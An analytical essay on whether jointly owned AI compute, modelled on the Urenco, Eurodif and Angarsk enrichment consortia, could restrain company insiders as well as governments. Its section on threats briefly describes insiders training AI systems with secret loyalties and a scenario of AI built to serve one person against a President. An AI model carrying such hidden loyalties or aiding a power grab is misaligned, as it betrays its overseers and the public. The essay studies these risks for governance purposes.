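# State-Owned Nuclear Consortia and Private AI Companies: Could Joint Ownership Restrain Insiders as Well as Governments?

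## What is being compared, and why might the kind of owner matter?

An enrichment consortium is a company with owners from several countries. It raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium to make reactor fuel. The usual examples are Urenco, which is British, Dutch and German, the French-led Eurodif, and the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence cite these ventures as precedents. Under these proposals, several countries would jointly own the data centres behind the most capable AI models, in the hope that the partners would watch one another.

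Governments and state companies held most of the shares in the nuclear consortia, and governments can sign treaties about what they will and won't do. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are mostly private. Their leaders don't sign treaties, and some people worry that one of these leaders might use AI to take political power. An arrangement that stops governments from cheating one another might do little to prevent this.

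### Enrichment plants and frontier clusters

Natural uranium is a mixture of two main isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the rest is almost entirely uranium-238. Common power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, and a bomb needs about 90%. Most modern plants enrich uranium with centrifuges. Each machine spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier atoms drift outwards and the gas left near the middle is slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, operators pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next.

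The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* explains that a fuel plant and a weapons plant differ in how the centrifuges are piped together, and that a plant sized to supply one power station could make enough highly enriched uranium for about twenty bombs a year. Starting with a stock of reactor fuel cuts the time needed to make bomb-grade material by more than 65%. Although reactor fuel is enriched to only 4% and weapons-grade uranium to 90%, most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed in the early stages. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, compared with 24 at 4% enrichment and four at 20%. This is why the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) puts 20% enrichment at about 90% of the effort needed to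 produce weapons-grade uranium.

The industry's own description is more reassuring. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* describes weapons uranium as the product of plants "specially designed" for the purpose. Both accounts can be true, because a fuel plant as it stands doesn't produce bomb material, but its owner could rearrange it to do so. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the plant itself about what the owner will do with it next year. The case for safeguards (inspections and accounting that check whether anyone diverts nuclear material from its declared use) starts from this problem.

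A frontier cluster is a data centre, or a linked group of them, large enough to train or run frontier models at scale. It contains thousands of specialised chips wired together to work as one machine. During training, the chips process a huge body of text, images and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. During deployment, copies of the finished model write code, answer questions or carry out longer jobs. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), so whoever can train a model can also run a great many copies of it.

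Data centres that can host major AI training runs have grown quickly. *Compute at Scale* (2023) put their size at 10 to 100 megawatts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gave the example of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside a nuclear power station.

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. Both facilities are expensive, and their products can be used safely or harmfully. They also list differences. A capable model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium. Uranium is easier for inspectors to trace because it is radioactive, unlike chips. The most serious difference for any control regime is that someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training, which has no obvious parallel in nuclear technology.

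For the question of who is in charge, I would count one further difference as important.

The managers of a nuclear fuel plant must re-pipe its cascades to make uranium for weapons, and someone must then build a bomb and find a way to deliver it. A person with enough access to an AI company's computing cluster can load a different program onto the chips that serve customers and run it the same day, without changing the hardware.

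### Shareholders, managers and treaties

A company belongs to its shareholders. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day with other managers. In practice, managers often have more power than the board, and the board more than the shareholders, because managers know far more about the business than directors who meet a few times a year, and directors know more than most shareholders.

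An owner's economic interest is its share of the company's profits and value. Control is the power to decide what the company does, through votes, appointments, vetoes or command of its operations. An owner can have much more of one than the other. Suppose a company has 100 shares, a founder holds ten of them with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other ninety with one vote each. The founder has 10% of the economic interest but 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. A government can also hold a golden share, a special share that lets it veto specified decisions, with almost no money at stake. A chief executive who owns no shares may still be the person whose instructions the engineers follow, and this kind of control could matter more than share ownership for the misuse of an AI system.

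A treaty creates duties for the parties that join it, which are states and sometimes international organisations. A company is normally not a party, so it owes nothing under the treaty itself. Governments bind companies through domestic law. For example, a state promises its treaty partners that nobody on its territory will enrich uranium beyond a certain level, then passes a statute or writes a licence condition that obliges the plant's operator to comply. If the operator breaks the rule, its own government must act. The other states can complain to that government, but they usually have no claim against the company.

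The kind of owner matters because a state that owns the operator can use its shareholder votes to replace the board, as well as legislate. A state that only hosts a private operator has legislation and whatever the company has agreed to by contract. Neither set of powers gives government officials direct control of daily operations.

### Insiders, power grabs and three threats

In US government usage, an insider risk arises when someone with authorised access misuses it to harm national security, government operations or sensitive information. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the idea to AI models that pursue goals their organisation did not intend. For joint ownership, it is more useful to define an insider narrowly, as an executive, founder or senior employee who can direct a company's AI systems or staff.

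Theft by staff is a separate problem. A company has access controls, logs and a security department to guard against an engineer who wants to copy the weights, but management oversees all of these, and a manager who can change the controls is harder to guard against. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts insider threats as one of the two main dangers from models that companies use internally, including the possibility that people inside a company use such a model for large-scale cyberattacks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats senior executives as the most significant security threat, because they may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them.

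A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take political power by illegitimate means. Winning an election, ordinary lobbying and holding a dominant market share do not count. The boundary is hard to draw when somebody bends the law without plainly breaking it. The AI company Anthropic sets a much higher threshold in the published rules for its Claude models, which forbid help with attempts to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate" degrees of absolute control. A local coup might not meet that threshold, but it would still be a power grab as defined here.

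A jointly owned facility could go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies.

The first threat is government misuse. The host state, where the plant or cluster stands, might expel its partners and take over the facility, or a head of state might use the cluster's AI systems against political opponents. The nuclear consortia are relevant mainly to this threat, because they were a response to the fear that a government would use fuel technology to make bombs.

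In company misuse, the people who run the facility use it for their own ends and hide this from the owners. For example, they might train an AI system to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Company misuse can happen without private ownership. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the US government centralises AI development under a single appointed scientist, who then builds systems loyal to himself and uses them against the President.

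In collusion, officials and company leaders act together. A government that would normally investigate the company has a reason not to, and executives who might have refused an unlawful order have a reason to carry it out. A safeguard that relies on the state to police the company, or on the company to resist the state, therefore fails, even if it works well against either one acting alone. Foreign co-owners could still object if they found out.

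### The argument under test

The worry about private owners can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. States owned the nuclear consortia.
2. Treaties can bind states.
3. Private companies build frontier AI.
4. The leaders of those companies could attempt a power grab.
5. So joint ownership on the nuclear model would leave a gap: it would restrain governments and miss the insiders.

The evidence on the first premise is in share registers, shareholder agreements and the rules for appointing directors. Private utilities hold a third of Urenco, so it matters whether those shares gave them real influence over decisions or mostly a claim on profits. State ownership of a shareholder also doesn't show who ran the plant.

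The second premise is legally true, but the argument also needs the treaties to have changed what governments did with the plants. Relevant evidence would include the duties in the treaties, the terms for withdrawal, and what happened when partners disagreed. A case in which partners stopped a government from doing something it wanted to do with a plant would be stronger evidence than the treaty text.

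On the third, the public figures are suggestive but easy to misread. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies were involved in 27% of them. Among projects designated for AI, those involving American companies made up 93% of the value. The US government directly sponsored 0.8% of the 775 projects. These figures suggest a private industry, but they count companies that only supplied or assembled hardware, and domestic governments often helped to pay. They also leave out the United States, which has approximately 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Better evidence would show who holds votes and vetoes in the handful of companies at the frontier, and whether any government does.

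In the fourth premise, "could" covers ability, opportunity and inclination. On ability, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the prospect that companies will acquire intelligence analysis and cyberweapons on a par with those of states, without the democratic checks. Forethought says its scenarios depend on AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, so tests of newer models help show how near the danger is. Opportunity depends on access rights, logs and who can overrule a chief executive. Forethought cites over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but these are a limited guide because soldiers and other established elites carried them out and had to persuade human followers.

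Inclination is the hardest to observe. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an interviewer he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power had gathered in a few companies "almost by accident". Anthropic's rules for Claude, as quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, require the model to refuse help with illegitimate concentrations of power even when Anthropic asks, a notable acknowledgement that the company's own leadership is a possible culprit. This evidence is not enough to estimate odds, and a chief executive's candour about the general problem is weak evidence about what he or his rivals would do given the chance.

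The conclusion follows only if joint ownership restrains people solely through the owners' treaty duties, which the four premises do not establish. If co-owners also choose the directors, post their own staff at the site or hold one of several keys needed to start a training run, they might catch a disloyal executive whether the shareholders are ministries or pension funds. If they do none of this, a state-owned consortium might also fail to restrain insiders. The evidence that matters most for the fifth step is therefore about daily operations at jointly owned plants: who could give an order, who would have seen it, and who could have refused.

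## Who owned Urenco, Eurodif and Angarsk, and who controlled them?

States own two-thirds of Urenco, so it is only partly a state-owned consortium. Eurodif and Angarsk were more fully state-owned, but in each, one state had nearly all the control.

### Urenco's private third

The British government holds one third of Urenco through a company called Enrichment Investments Limited, and the Dutch government holds another through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN). Two electricity companies, E.ON and RWE, own the German third equally through a holding company, Uranit. Urenco's *Governance* and *Annual Report 2022* both give these figures. The German state holds no shares but takes part through the Joint Committee, the body of government representatives that supervises Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo.

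Private companies used to own far more of the Dutch third of Urenco. When the state and five companies set up UCN in 1969, the state took 55%. Philips, Shell and the mining and chemicals company DSM had 10% each, and two engineering groups, Rijn-Schelde-Verolme and VMF-Stork, had 7.5% each. DSM was a state company, so private owners held 35% of UCN, or about 12% of Urenco. The original plan was for the state to reduce its holding over time, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Jaarverslag 2009 Beheer Staatsdeelnemingen* (2010), its annual report on state shareholdings.

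In October 1976 all five companies declined to help pay for the expansion to commercial plants, which the minister responsible estimated at about 700 million guilders. Het Financieele Dagblad's *Bedrijfsleven haakt af bij verdere investeringen in fabrieken voor uraniumverrijking volgens UC-proces* (1976) printed their reasons. Philips said that energy lay outside its business and that it had joined partly because a minister urged it to. VMF-Stork wanted to build enrichment equipment and had never intended to finance more than the pilot plant. Shell thought any expansion should be the government's responsibility, because whether the project could be profitable depended largely on international politics.

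The Dutch state financed the expansion alone, which cut the companies' share of UCN from 45% to 1.1%. In November 2009 it bought the remaining shares for about €17 million rather than see them sold to another private party. The state became UCN's sole owner largely because private investors lost interest.

Germany's third, by contrast, stayed with companies. A history of Urenco by Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a nuclear documentation centre that works with anti-nuclear groups, says that West Germany classified centrifuge research in 1961 and then moved the work to a company. That company later became a partner in Uranit, which was founded in August 1969. A chart in the WISE Uranium Project's *URENCO Company Links*, which predates the Dutch buyout, shows Uranit owned half by E.ON and half by Nukem, then a wholly owned subsidiary of RWE. The British state owned its third throughout,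 for many years through British Nuclear Fuels.

For roughly two decades, until 1993, the partners' equal thirds applied to Urenco Ltd, which was mainly a joint sales company, and much less to the centrifuge plants. Bannink describes the plants in that period, at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, as more or less national. According to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the partners first intended to own every plant equally. By the mid-1970s they disagreed about when to build and how to sell, so they switched to two-thirds national ownership and one-third for the partners. The national share later rose to 90%, and Urenco Ltd became the owner of all the plants only in August 1993.

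At Urenco, staff of different nationalities worked together before ownership was mixed. An enrichment plant on German soil was politically awkward around 1970, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands, as a Dutch-German plant with an international team. Today Urenco's board and executives run the company. The Joint Committee meets the executives periodically but has no role in operations.

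All three partners had a right to each other's advances in centrifuge technology. But they had already spent heavily on rival designs, and in 1974 they agreed to let each country continue with its own. Since 2003 a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, has developed and built the centrifuges. Urenco and the French nuclear company now called Orano have each owned half of it since 2006. Bannink calls the plants that use these machines "black boxes", because in principle their operators have no access to the technology inside. The manager of a Urenco plant can run thousands of centrifuges without knowing how to make one. This separation limits what one insider could take, but it doesn't stop a manager from misusing the machines already on site.

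Urenco has been an English private limited company since August 1971, so English company law governs its directors. Each plant also needs licences from the country where it stands. This requirement has had some practical effect, as the Dutch Council of State annulled several licences for the Almelo plant.

The best evidence of how much power Urenco's private owners had is their attempt to sell their third of the company. RWE and E.ON were looking for buyers by 2011, the year Germany decided to phase out nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that the German economics ministry would agree to new shareholders only if Urenco stayed viable and its technology stayed safe from proliferation. Britain also wanted to sell. In April 2013 it announced that its Dutch and German partners had agreed, but two days later a Dutch minister said his government had not agreed.

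The Dutch government finally agreed in May 2013 to sell its shares in Urenco, provided it could protect the public interest by some means other than ownership. Its *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) explained that Britain and the Netherlands together held a majority, which was enough to supervise the company, and that losing this public majority would be undesirable. The German government owned no shares and had already had to rely on other means for decades. In February 2015 the press reported that it planned to reserve a right to intervene in company decisions and dismiss directors after a sale if it feared a breach of non-proliferation policy.

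The sale had failed by 2016. Bannink explains that the owners wanted to leave but also wanted to keep buyers under control. According to a November 2016 article he cites, the Dutch minister blamed the German shareholders for the deadlock, so these utilities may have had real bargaining power over the terms. They still hold their one-third stake, about fifteen years after they began trying to sell it.

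E.ON and RWE therefore look like investors with a large claim on profits and limited freedom to use or sell it. Two governments could outvote them, and a third, their own, could object to a buyer. This is evidence that private investors can own part of a consortium without taking it over, but it is weaker evidence about a company whose private owners also run it.

### Eurodif: how 43% became a majority

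Eurodif, founded in 1973, built a single plant in southern France that used gaseous diffusion, an older method than the centrifuge. Pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Making reactor fuel takes over a thousand of these stages.

Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a list of Eurodif's shareholders from a 1977 report by two staff members at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant in the United States. France held 28%, Italy 25%, Belgium 11% and Spain 11%. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian.

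France owned 28% of Eurodif directly and 60% of Sofidif, a holding company that owned another 25%. Iran owned the other 40% of Sofidif. France's economic interest in Eurodif was therefore 43% (28% plus 60% of 25%), and Iran's was 10%. But a holding company casts its votes in one block, so if Sofidif's majority owner decided how it voted, France controlled 53% of the votes in Eurodif.

| Country | Direct shares | Interest through Sofidif | Total economic interest | Votes controlled |
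|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 28% | 15% | 43% | 53% |
| Italy | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Belgium | 11% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| Spain | 11% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| Iran | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

If France and Iran had instead held their interests directly, France would have had 43% of the votes, and the other four countries together could have outvoted it with 57%. Putting Iran's money into Sofidif turned a French minority into a majority. This assumes one vote per share and no side agreement that gave Iran a say over Sofidif's vote. If Sofidif needed a two-thirds majority for major changes, Iran's 40% could have blocked them, but that would have been a veto over the holding company, not the plant.

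The partners repeated the structure in 1975 with Coredif, a company set up to study demand and perhaps build a second plant. Eurodif owned 51% of it, France 29% and Iran 20%. Including their stakes held through Eurodif, France's economic interest was about 51% and Iran's about 25%. France would have controlled 80% of the votes.

The 1977 list gives the shares at only one point in time, and the Oak Ridge report warned that they changed. The IAEA's expert group puts Italy's initial share of production at 23%. Each partner's investment fixed its share of the output, which it had to take and pay for whether or not it needed the fuel. Italy couldn't use its share when its nuclear programme slowed, and tried to renegotiate. Later changes mostly favoured France, whose share grew as Italy and Iran pulled back.

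French control went well beyond the votes. The state-owned company Cogema, later part of Areva, ran the plant, and only France had the technology for the barriers. French law alone governed the plant's operation, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Excluding the other partners from running the plant kept the technology from spreading. It also left them badly placed to judge decisions such as whether to invest in a new process, because their directors would have had to rely on what the French operator chose to tell them.

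### Iran's loan, and the fuel it never received

Accounts differ on when Iran joined Eurodif. Arms Control Today and the IAEA's expert group both list it among the original five partners. Lowry writes that Sweden was a founder in 1973 and sold its 10% to Iran in 1975. He leaves Italy out of his list of founders, so his account needs some caution, but it fits the other evidence better. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) traced the nuclear arrangements between France and Iran to an agreement of 1974, a year after Eurodif was founded. Iran's 10% economic interest also matches the share that Sweden reportedly sold. Iran most likely agreed to take part in 1974 and received its shares the following year.

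Iran's main contribution was a $1 billion loan, which the Shah's government made to the French Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. In 1977 Iran paid a further $180 million in advance for enrichment. After the 1979 revolution the new government, which at first had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. The plant started up that year, but Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

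Iran then claimed repayment of its loan with interest, and Eurodif claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. According to the case report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, Eurodif and Sofidif persuaded the commercial court in Paris to freeze about nine billion francs that France owed Iran under the loan. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, yet the company went to court to block Iran's own money, which suggests that the stake brought Iran little influence. Iran appealed, and the resulting judgment, *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1982), dealt with when a foreign state's property is immune from seizure.

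France and Iran negotiated a partial agreement on the loan in October 1986, when French officials hoped that Tehran would help free French hostages in Lebanon, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reported. France made the first repayment, $330 million, the next month. In May 1987 the Iranian parliament approved international arbitration over the loan, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*.

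By July 1991 the two foreign ministers were ready to sign a final deal, but Iran then asked for enriched uranium. French newspapers quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* said that France refused and that the Iranian minister went home without an agreement. The newspapers pointed out that Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the material.

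The two governments settled at the end of the year. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurer. Iran kept its shares in Sofidif but got no fuel. France argued that the old supply contract had expired in 1990, and its foreign ministry later said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to enriched uranium and no access to technology.

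Iran still had seats on Sofidif's board and a claim to dividends. The Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility* described documents showing that Iran's vice-president was choosing new representatives for the board in 2006 and that Sofidif had earned £12 million from Eurodif in 2005. The dividends stopped too in 2007, when France refused to authorise the payment after the United Nations Security Council told states to freeze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

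Iran treats the episode as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. It is good evidence that a minority shareholder cannot make the host state deliver. It is weaker evidence of French bad faith, since Iran cancelled first, for its own reasons, and most of the disputed money was a loan, not share capital. Anyone mainly worried about weapons might count the refusal as a success, because France could withhold enriched uranium from a government it distrusted without buying out Iran's shares.

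### Angarsk: a small company beside a Russian plant

Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in May 2007. Russia set out the terms in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007). The centre would be a joint-stock company, and its members would have guaranteed access to enrichment and a right to dividends. Russia would keep national control over the uranium and would not share its enrichment technology. A joint committee of the members' governments would have only an advisory role.

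Ruchkin (2007), in *International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) in Angarsk (Russia)*, described the company more generously, as one that its shareholders would manage together under Russian law. At first it would have no enrichment capacity and would place orders with the Russian state plant on the same site. That plant might later exchange some capacity for shares.

Russia began with 90% of the Angarsk centre and Kazakhstan with 10%. Ukraine's state company Nuclear Fuel acquired another 10% on 5 October 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Armenia agreed to take 10% in May 2012, which left Russia with 70%, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* (2012). The original plan would have kept Russia's share at 51% or more, as Atomic-Energy.ru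 (2008) reported it.

Judging by the price, the newcomers were buying very little. Ukraine and Armenia each paid 2.6 million roubles, about $77,500 in Armenia's case, which values the whole centre at roughly $775,000, too little to buy an industrial enrichment plant. The shares alone did not provide fuel either. When Nuclear Fuel joined, it told the Kyiv Post (2010) that it would soon agree on a procedure for buying enrichment, and the supply contract followed in 2012.

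A second Russian-Kazakh venture, the Uranium Enrichment Centre, is easy to confuse with the international centre at Angarsk. Kazakhstan's state uranium company, Kazatomprom, and a Russian partner set it up in 2006 as equal owners. The venture considered expanding capacity at Angarsk but dropped the idea in 2010 and relied on a plant in the Urals, of which it owned 25% plus one share. In 2020 Kazatomprom sold all but one share of its half to the Russian fuel company TVEL for 6.25 billion roubles (about $100 million), as World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale* confirmed, but Kazakhstan stayed in the international centre. The sale price was over 2,000 times what Ukraine had paid for its Angarsk shares. Inflation explains some of the difference, but the Uranium Enrichment Centre also owned part of a working plant.

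Ukraine stayed in the centre after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In an interview probably from 2017, ten years after the founding agreement, the centre's director still counted Ukraine among the shareholders and planned a new three-year contract with it (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine plan to sign new contract on uranium supplies*). The full-scale invasion of 2022 ended that relationship in practice. On 5 February 2023 Ukraine imposed fifty-year sanctions on the centre under the same presidential decree that covers Rosatom (BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana*). There is no public report that Ukraine sold or surrendered its 10%, so it may still be a shareholder.

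Ukraine has stopped using Russian fuel. It gets its enriched uranium from Urenco, under a contract that runs to 2035 according to Interfax's *Ukraine's Energoatom extends enriched uranium contract with Urenco to 2035*. Ukraine has no shares in Urenco, but an ordinary contract with a supplier it trusted was more useful to it than part-ownership of a centre in Russia.

### What a minority share gave its holder

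The IAEA's expert group distinguished several levels of involvement in a joint plant: buying its output, owning shares, taking part in management, helping to operate it and, at the deepest level, sharing in research, design and construction. The junior partners in Eurodif and Angarsk did not go beyond owning shares. Urenco's partners were involved at most of these levels, and any one of them could also block a sale to an outside country, because such contracts needed unanimous agreement.

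Unlike Iran and Ukraine, the three Urenco countries also had centrifuge plants on their own territory, Britain and the Netherlands from the 1970s and Germany from 1985. If one of them had seized the plant on its soil, the other two could still have enriched uranium. Iran's only remedies against France were lawsuits and diplomacy, which eventually recovered its money but couldn't produce fuel.

A minority owner was protected by a large enough block of votes, a veto, knowledge of the technology or a plant at home. Whether the owner was a state or a company seems to have mattered less. Iran's government had a signed agreement but no votes of its own in Eurodif, while two electricity companies hold a third of Urenco.

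Most of these protections work against another government. To guard against a disloyal manager, an owner needs people on site who understand what they see. Urenco had multinational teams, but Eurodif's foreign partners took no part in operations, so they would probably have relied on France to tell them if a French manager had misused the plant.

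## How did the Urenco treaty bind the states and the company?

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands made promises to one another in the Treaty of Almelo, which also set up the Joint Committee to supervise Urenco. The company must carry out the committee's directives, whoever owns its shares. But the committee acts only when all three governments agree, and the treaty gives it no express power to appoint or dismiss the people who run the company.

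### Equal shares, for states or for companies

The governments signed the treaty in March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The UK Government published the English text as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971). In Article I, the three states agreed to promote joint companies that would build and run centrifuge plants as commercial businesses. Each state was entitled to an equal interest in these companies, which it could take up itself or pass to "commercial entities nominated by it".

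This is why the three thirds could have such different owners. Private ownership was part of the design from the start, but any change in the composition of the joint companies needs the Joint Committee's approval. RWE and E.ON therefore can't sell to an outsider unless the British, Dutch and German governments all consent.

### What the Joint Committee decides

Each government has one representative and one vote on the committee, the chair rotates every year, and every decision has to be unanimous. Under Article II, the committee decides on any proposal to export equipment or enriched uranium from the three countries, to transfer knowledge of the centrifuges abroad, or to license its use there. It also approves the sites of major plants, the founding documents of the joint companies and any later changes to those documents, and decides questions about safeguards and the handling of secrets.

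At first the governments also had a say in the companies' finances. While the companies were building their first 350 tonnes of annual capacity, the committee had to approve any clause with major financial implications in the main contracts between them. The industry measures capacity in tonnes of separative work, the effort that goes into separating the isotopes. The German plant alone now has a licence for 4,500 tonnes a year, so the committee's approval power lapsed long ago.

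The committee's power over the company comes from Article II(7), which lets it issue directives based on its decisions and requires the joint companies to put them into effect. Urenco did not sign the treaty, so a government would probably have to enforce a directive through its own law or the founding documents that the committee had approved. Each directive has to follow from a decision on a listed subject, and the list does not include prices, staffing or the choice of directors.

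The committee's unanimity rule lets any one government stop Urenco from doing something that needs permission, such as exporting centrifuges. It also lets one government protect activity already under way that the other two want to stop. Suppose managers at the British plant were breaking the secrecy rules with the British government's approval. The Dutch and German representatives could object, but they couldn't issue a directive without the British vote. The rule is therefore much better suited to controlling exports than to dealing with collusion between a host state and the company.

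Outvoted or frustrated governments can also use the dispute process in Article VIII. The committee first tries to settle the matter, then the governments negotiate directly, and then any government involved can ask for arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, these two choose a chairman, and the panel reaches a final decision by majority. If a side fails to appoint anyone, the President of the European Court of Human Rights can do so. However, any other government can block the arbitration by objecting "on security grounds", and a government accused of misusing an enrichment plant could easily find such grounds.

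### What the states promised one another

Under Article III, no partner may exploit centrifuge enrichment commercially outside the joint venture, or help anyone else do so. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. If they decline and the government goes ahead, it must offer them the results on fair terms and wait another four months before using them.

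Article III also gave customers in the partner countries assurances of supply that Iran never had at Eurodif. The joint companies must use their "best endeavours" to fill those customers' orders, even if this means building new capacity. They must fill the orders if the customer's country covers whatever part of the extra cost the companies and the other governments won't pay.

Article VI requires the governments to ensure that nothing from the collaboration helps a country without nuclear weapons to acquire them. For this purpose, a country counts as having nuclear weapons only if it exploded one before 1967, so the rule covers West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain. The governments must also ensure that the joint companies don't produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. Under Article VII, inspectors check that the partners keep these promises. The original arrangement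 relied on the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), Britain's own accounting system and visits between the partners, along with any agreements they made with the IAEA.

A government could give a year's notice of withdrawal once the treaty had been in force for ten years, which made mid-1982 the earliest possible exit. After a withdrawal, the rules on secrecy, weapons and safeguards would continue until the partners agreed on replacements. The ban on separate commercial enrichment would not continue, so a state that left could become a competitor, subject to any terms it negotiated when leaving. All three states are still members.

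### Running the business and supervising it

Urenco's board and executives run the business, but the board needs the Joint Committee's approval to act on subjects that the treaty assigns to the committee (Hibbs and Rengifo, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, 2013).

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Daily operation of the plants | Urenco's executives |
| Strategy and major policies | Urenco's board |
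| Choice of directors | The shareholders |
| Sale of shares to a new owner | The shareholders, with the consent of all three governments |
| Site of a major new plant | Urenco, with the consent of all three governments |
| Export of centrifuge technology | All three governments |

The German government described this division in March 2026 in a written answer to members of parliament, the Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026). It said that it and its treaty partners supervised Urenco for non-proliferation purposes, while the company made its own business decisions. These included whether to trade with Russia, which Urenco stopped doing in February 2022, right after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to a ministry statement that the members quoted, management had stopped voluntarily and Germany had no legal basis to force it to. The government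 added that Urenco's earlier exports to Russia of depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, had not raised proliferation concerns for it.

Germany's role shows most clearly that a government can supervise the company without owning shares. The German government has the same vote and veto on the Joint Committee as the two states that own shares, while the private German shareholders, RWE and E.ON, have no seat there. Hibbs and Rengifo found that the private German shareholders had not challenged the governments' authority over centrifuge secrets since at least the mid-1990s.

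### New treaties for the United States and France

The governments extended these controls through further treaties when Urenco expanded. Before Urenco could share classified information for a planned American plant, the three states signed the Treaty of Washington with the United States in July 1992. The treaty applied the Almelo conditions to the plant, which opened in New Mexico in 2010 and now supplies roughly a third of American demand for enrichment, according to Power Magazine's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*.

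The Treaty of Cardiff followed in 2005, when France's Areva (now Orano) was about to buy half of the centrifuge maker, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). The treaty, published in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), sets up a second committee modelled on the one in the Treaty of Almelo. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands each have one vote on this Quadripartite Committee, which decides unanimously and can issue directives to ETC. The four states must approve any change in who controls ETC.

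The Cardiff treaty goes further than Almelo in separating ownership from knowledge. It requires the governments to ensure that no shareholder, public or private, gains access to classified information by owning shares in ETC, directly or through another company. This is a useful precedent for letting investors fund a dangerous technology without learning how it works, but it also means that a co-owner can't rely on its shareholding to find out what the engineers are doing.

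### The sale that tested public control

In 2013 all of Urenco's shareholders were willing to sell. Some estimates valued the company at around $15 billion, and press reports named possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Dutch officials thought the shares would fetch more if everyone sold at once, because a buyer could then take control.

Hibbs and Rengifo argued that a sale was unlikely to help anyone make a bomb. The governments, not the shareholders, were responsible for centrifuge secrets and would remain so under any owner. A new shareholder couldn't have a plant built in its own country unless all three governments agreed. It would also struggle to weaken the committees, since each government would have to accept any treaty amendment.

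British ministers took a similar approach. They were prepared to sell some or all of the British third if they could protect national security and non-proliferation and get value for money. The Dutch government, worried about losing the public majority, wanted the treaty governments to receive a set of rights that would override those of the new shareholders:

- to approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and to veto later sales of shares
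- to take away a shareholder's voting rights
- to oversee new enrichment contracts and the disposal of radioactive waste
- to have a say in hiring directors, and to dismiss any who put non-proliferation, nuclear safety or the supply of fuel at risk
- to approve changes in the company's structure

Some of these rights repeated what the Joint Committee could already do, such as approving a change of owner. The power to dismiss a director or suspend a shareholder's votes was new. The Dutch government evidently thought that its shares gave it control over people that its committee seat did not. Germany reportedly wanted a similar power later. For a committee worried about insiders, this power is the most important omission from the Almelo treaty.

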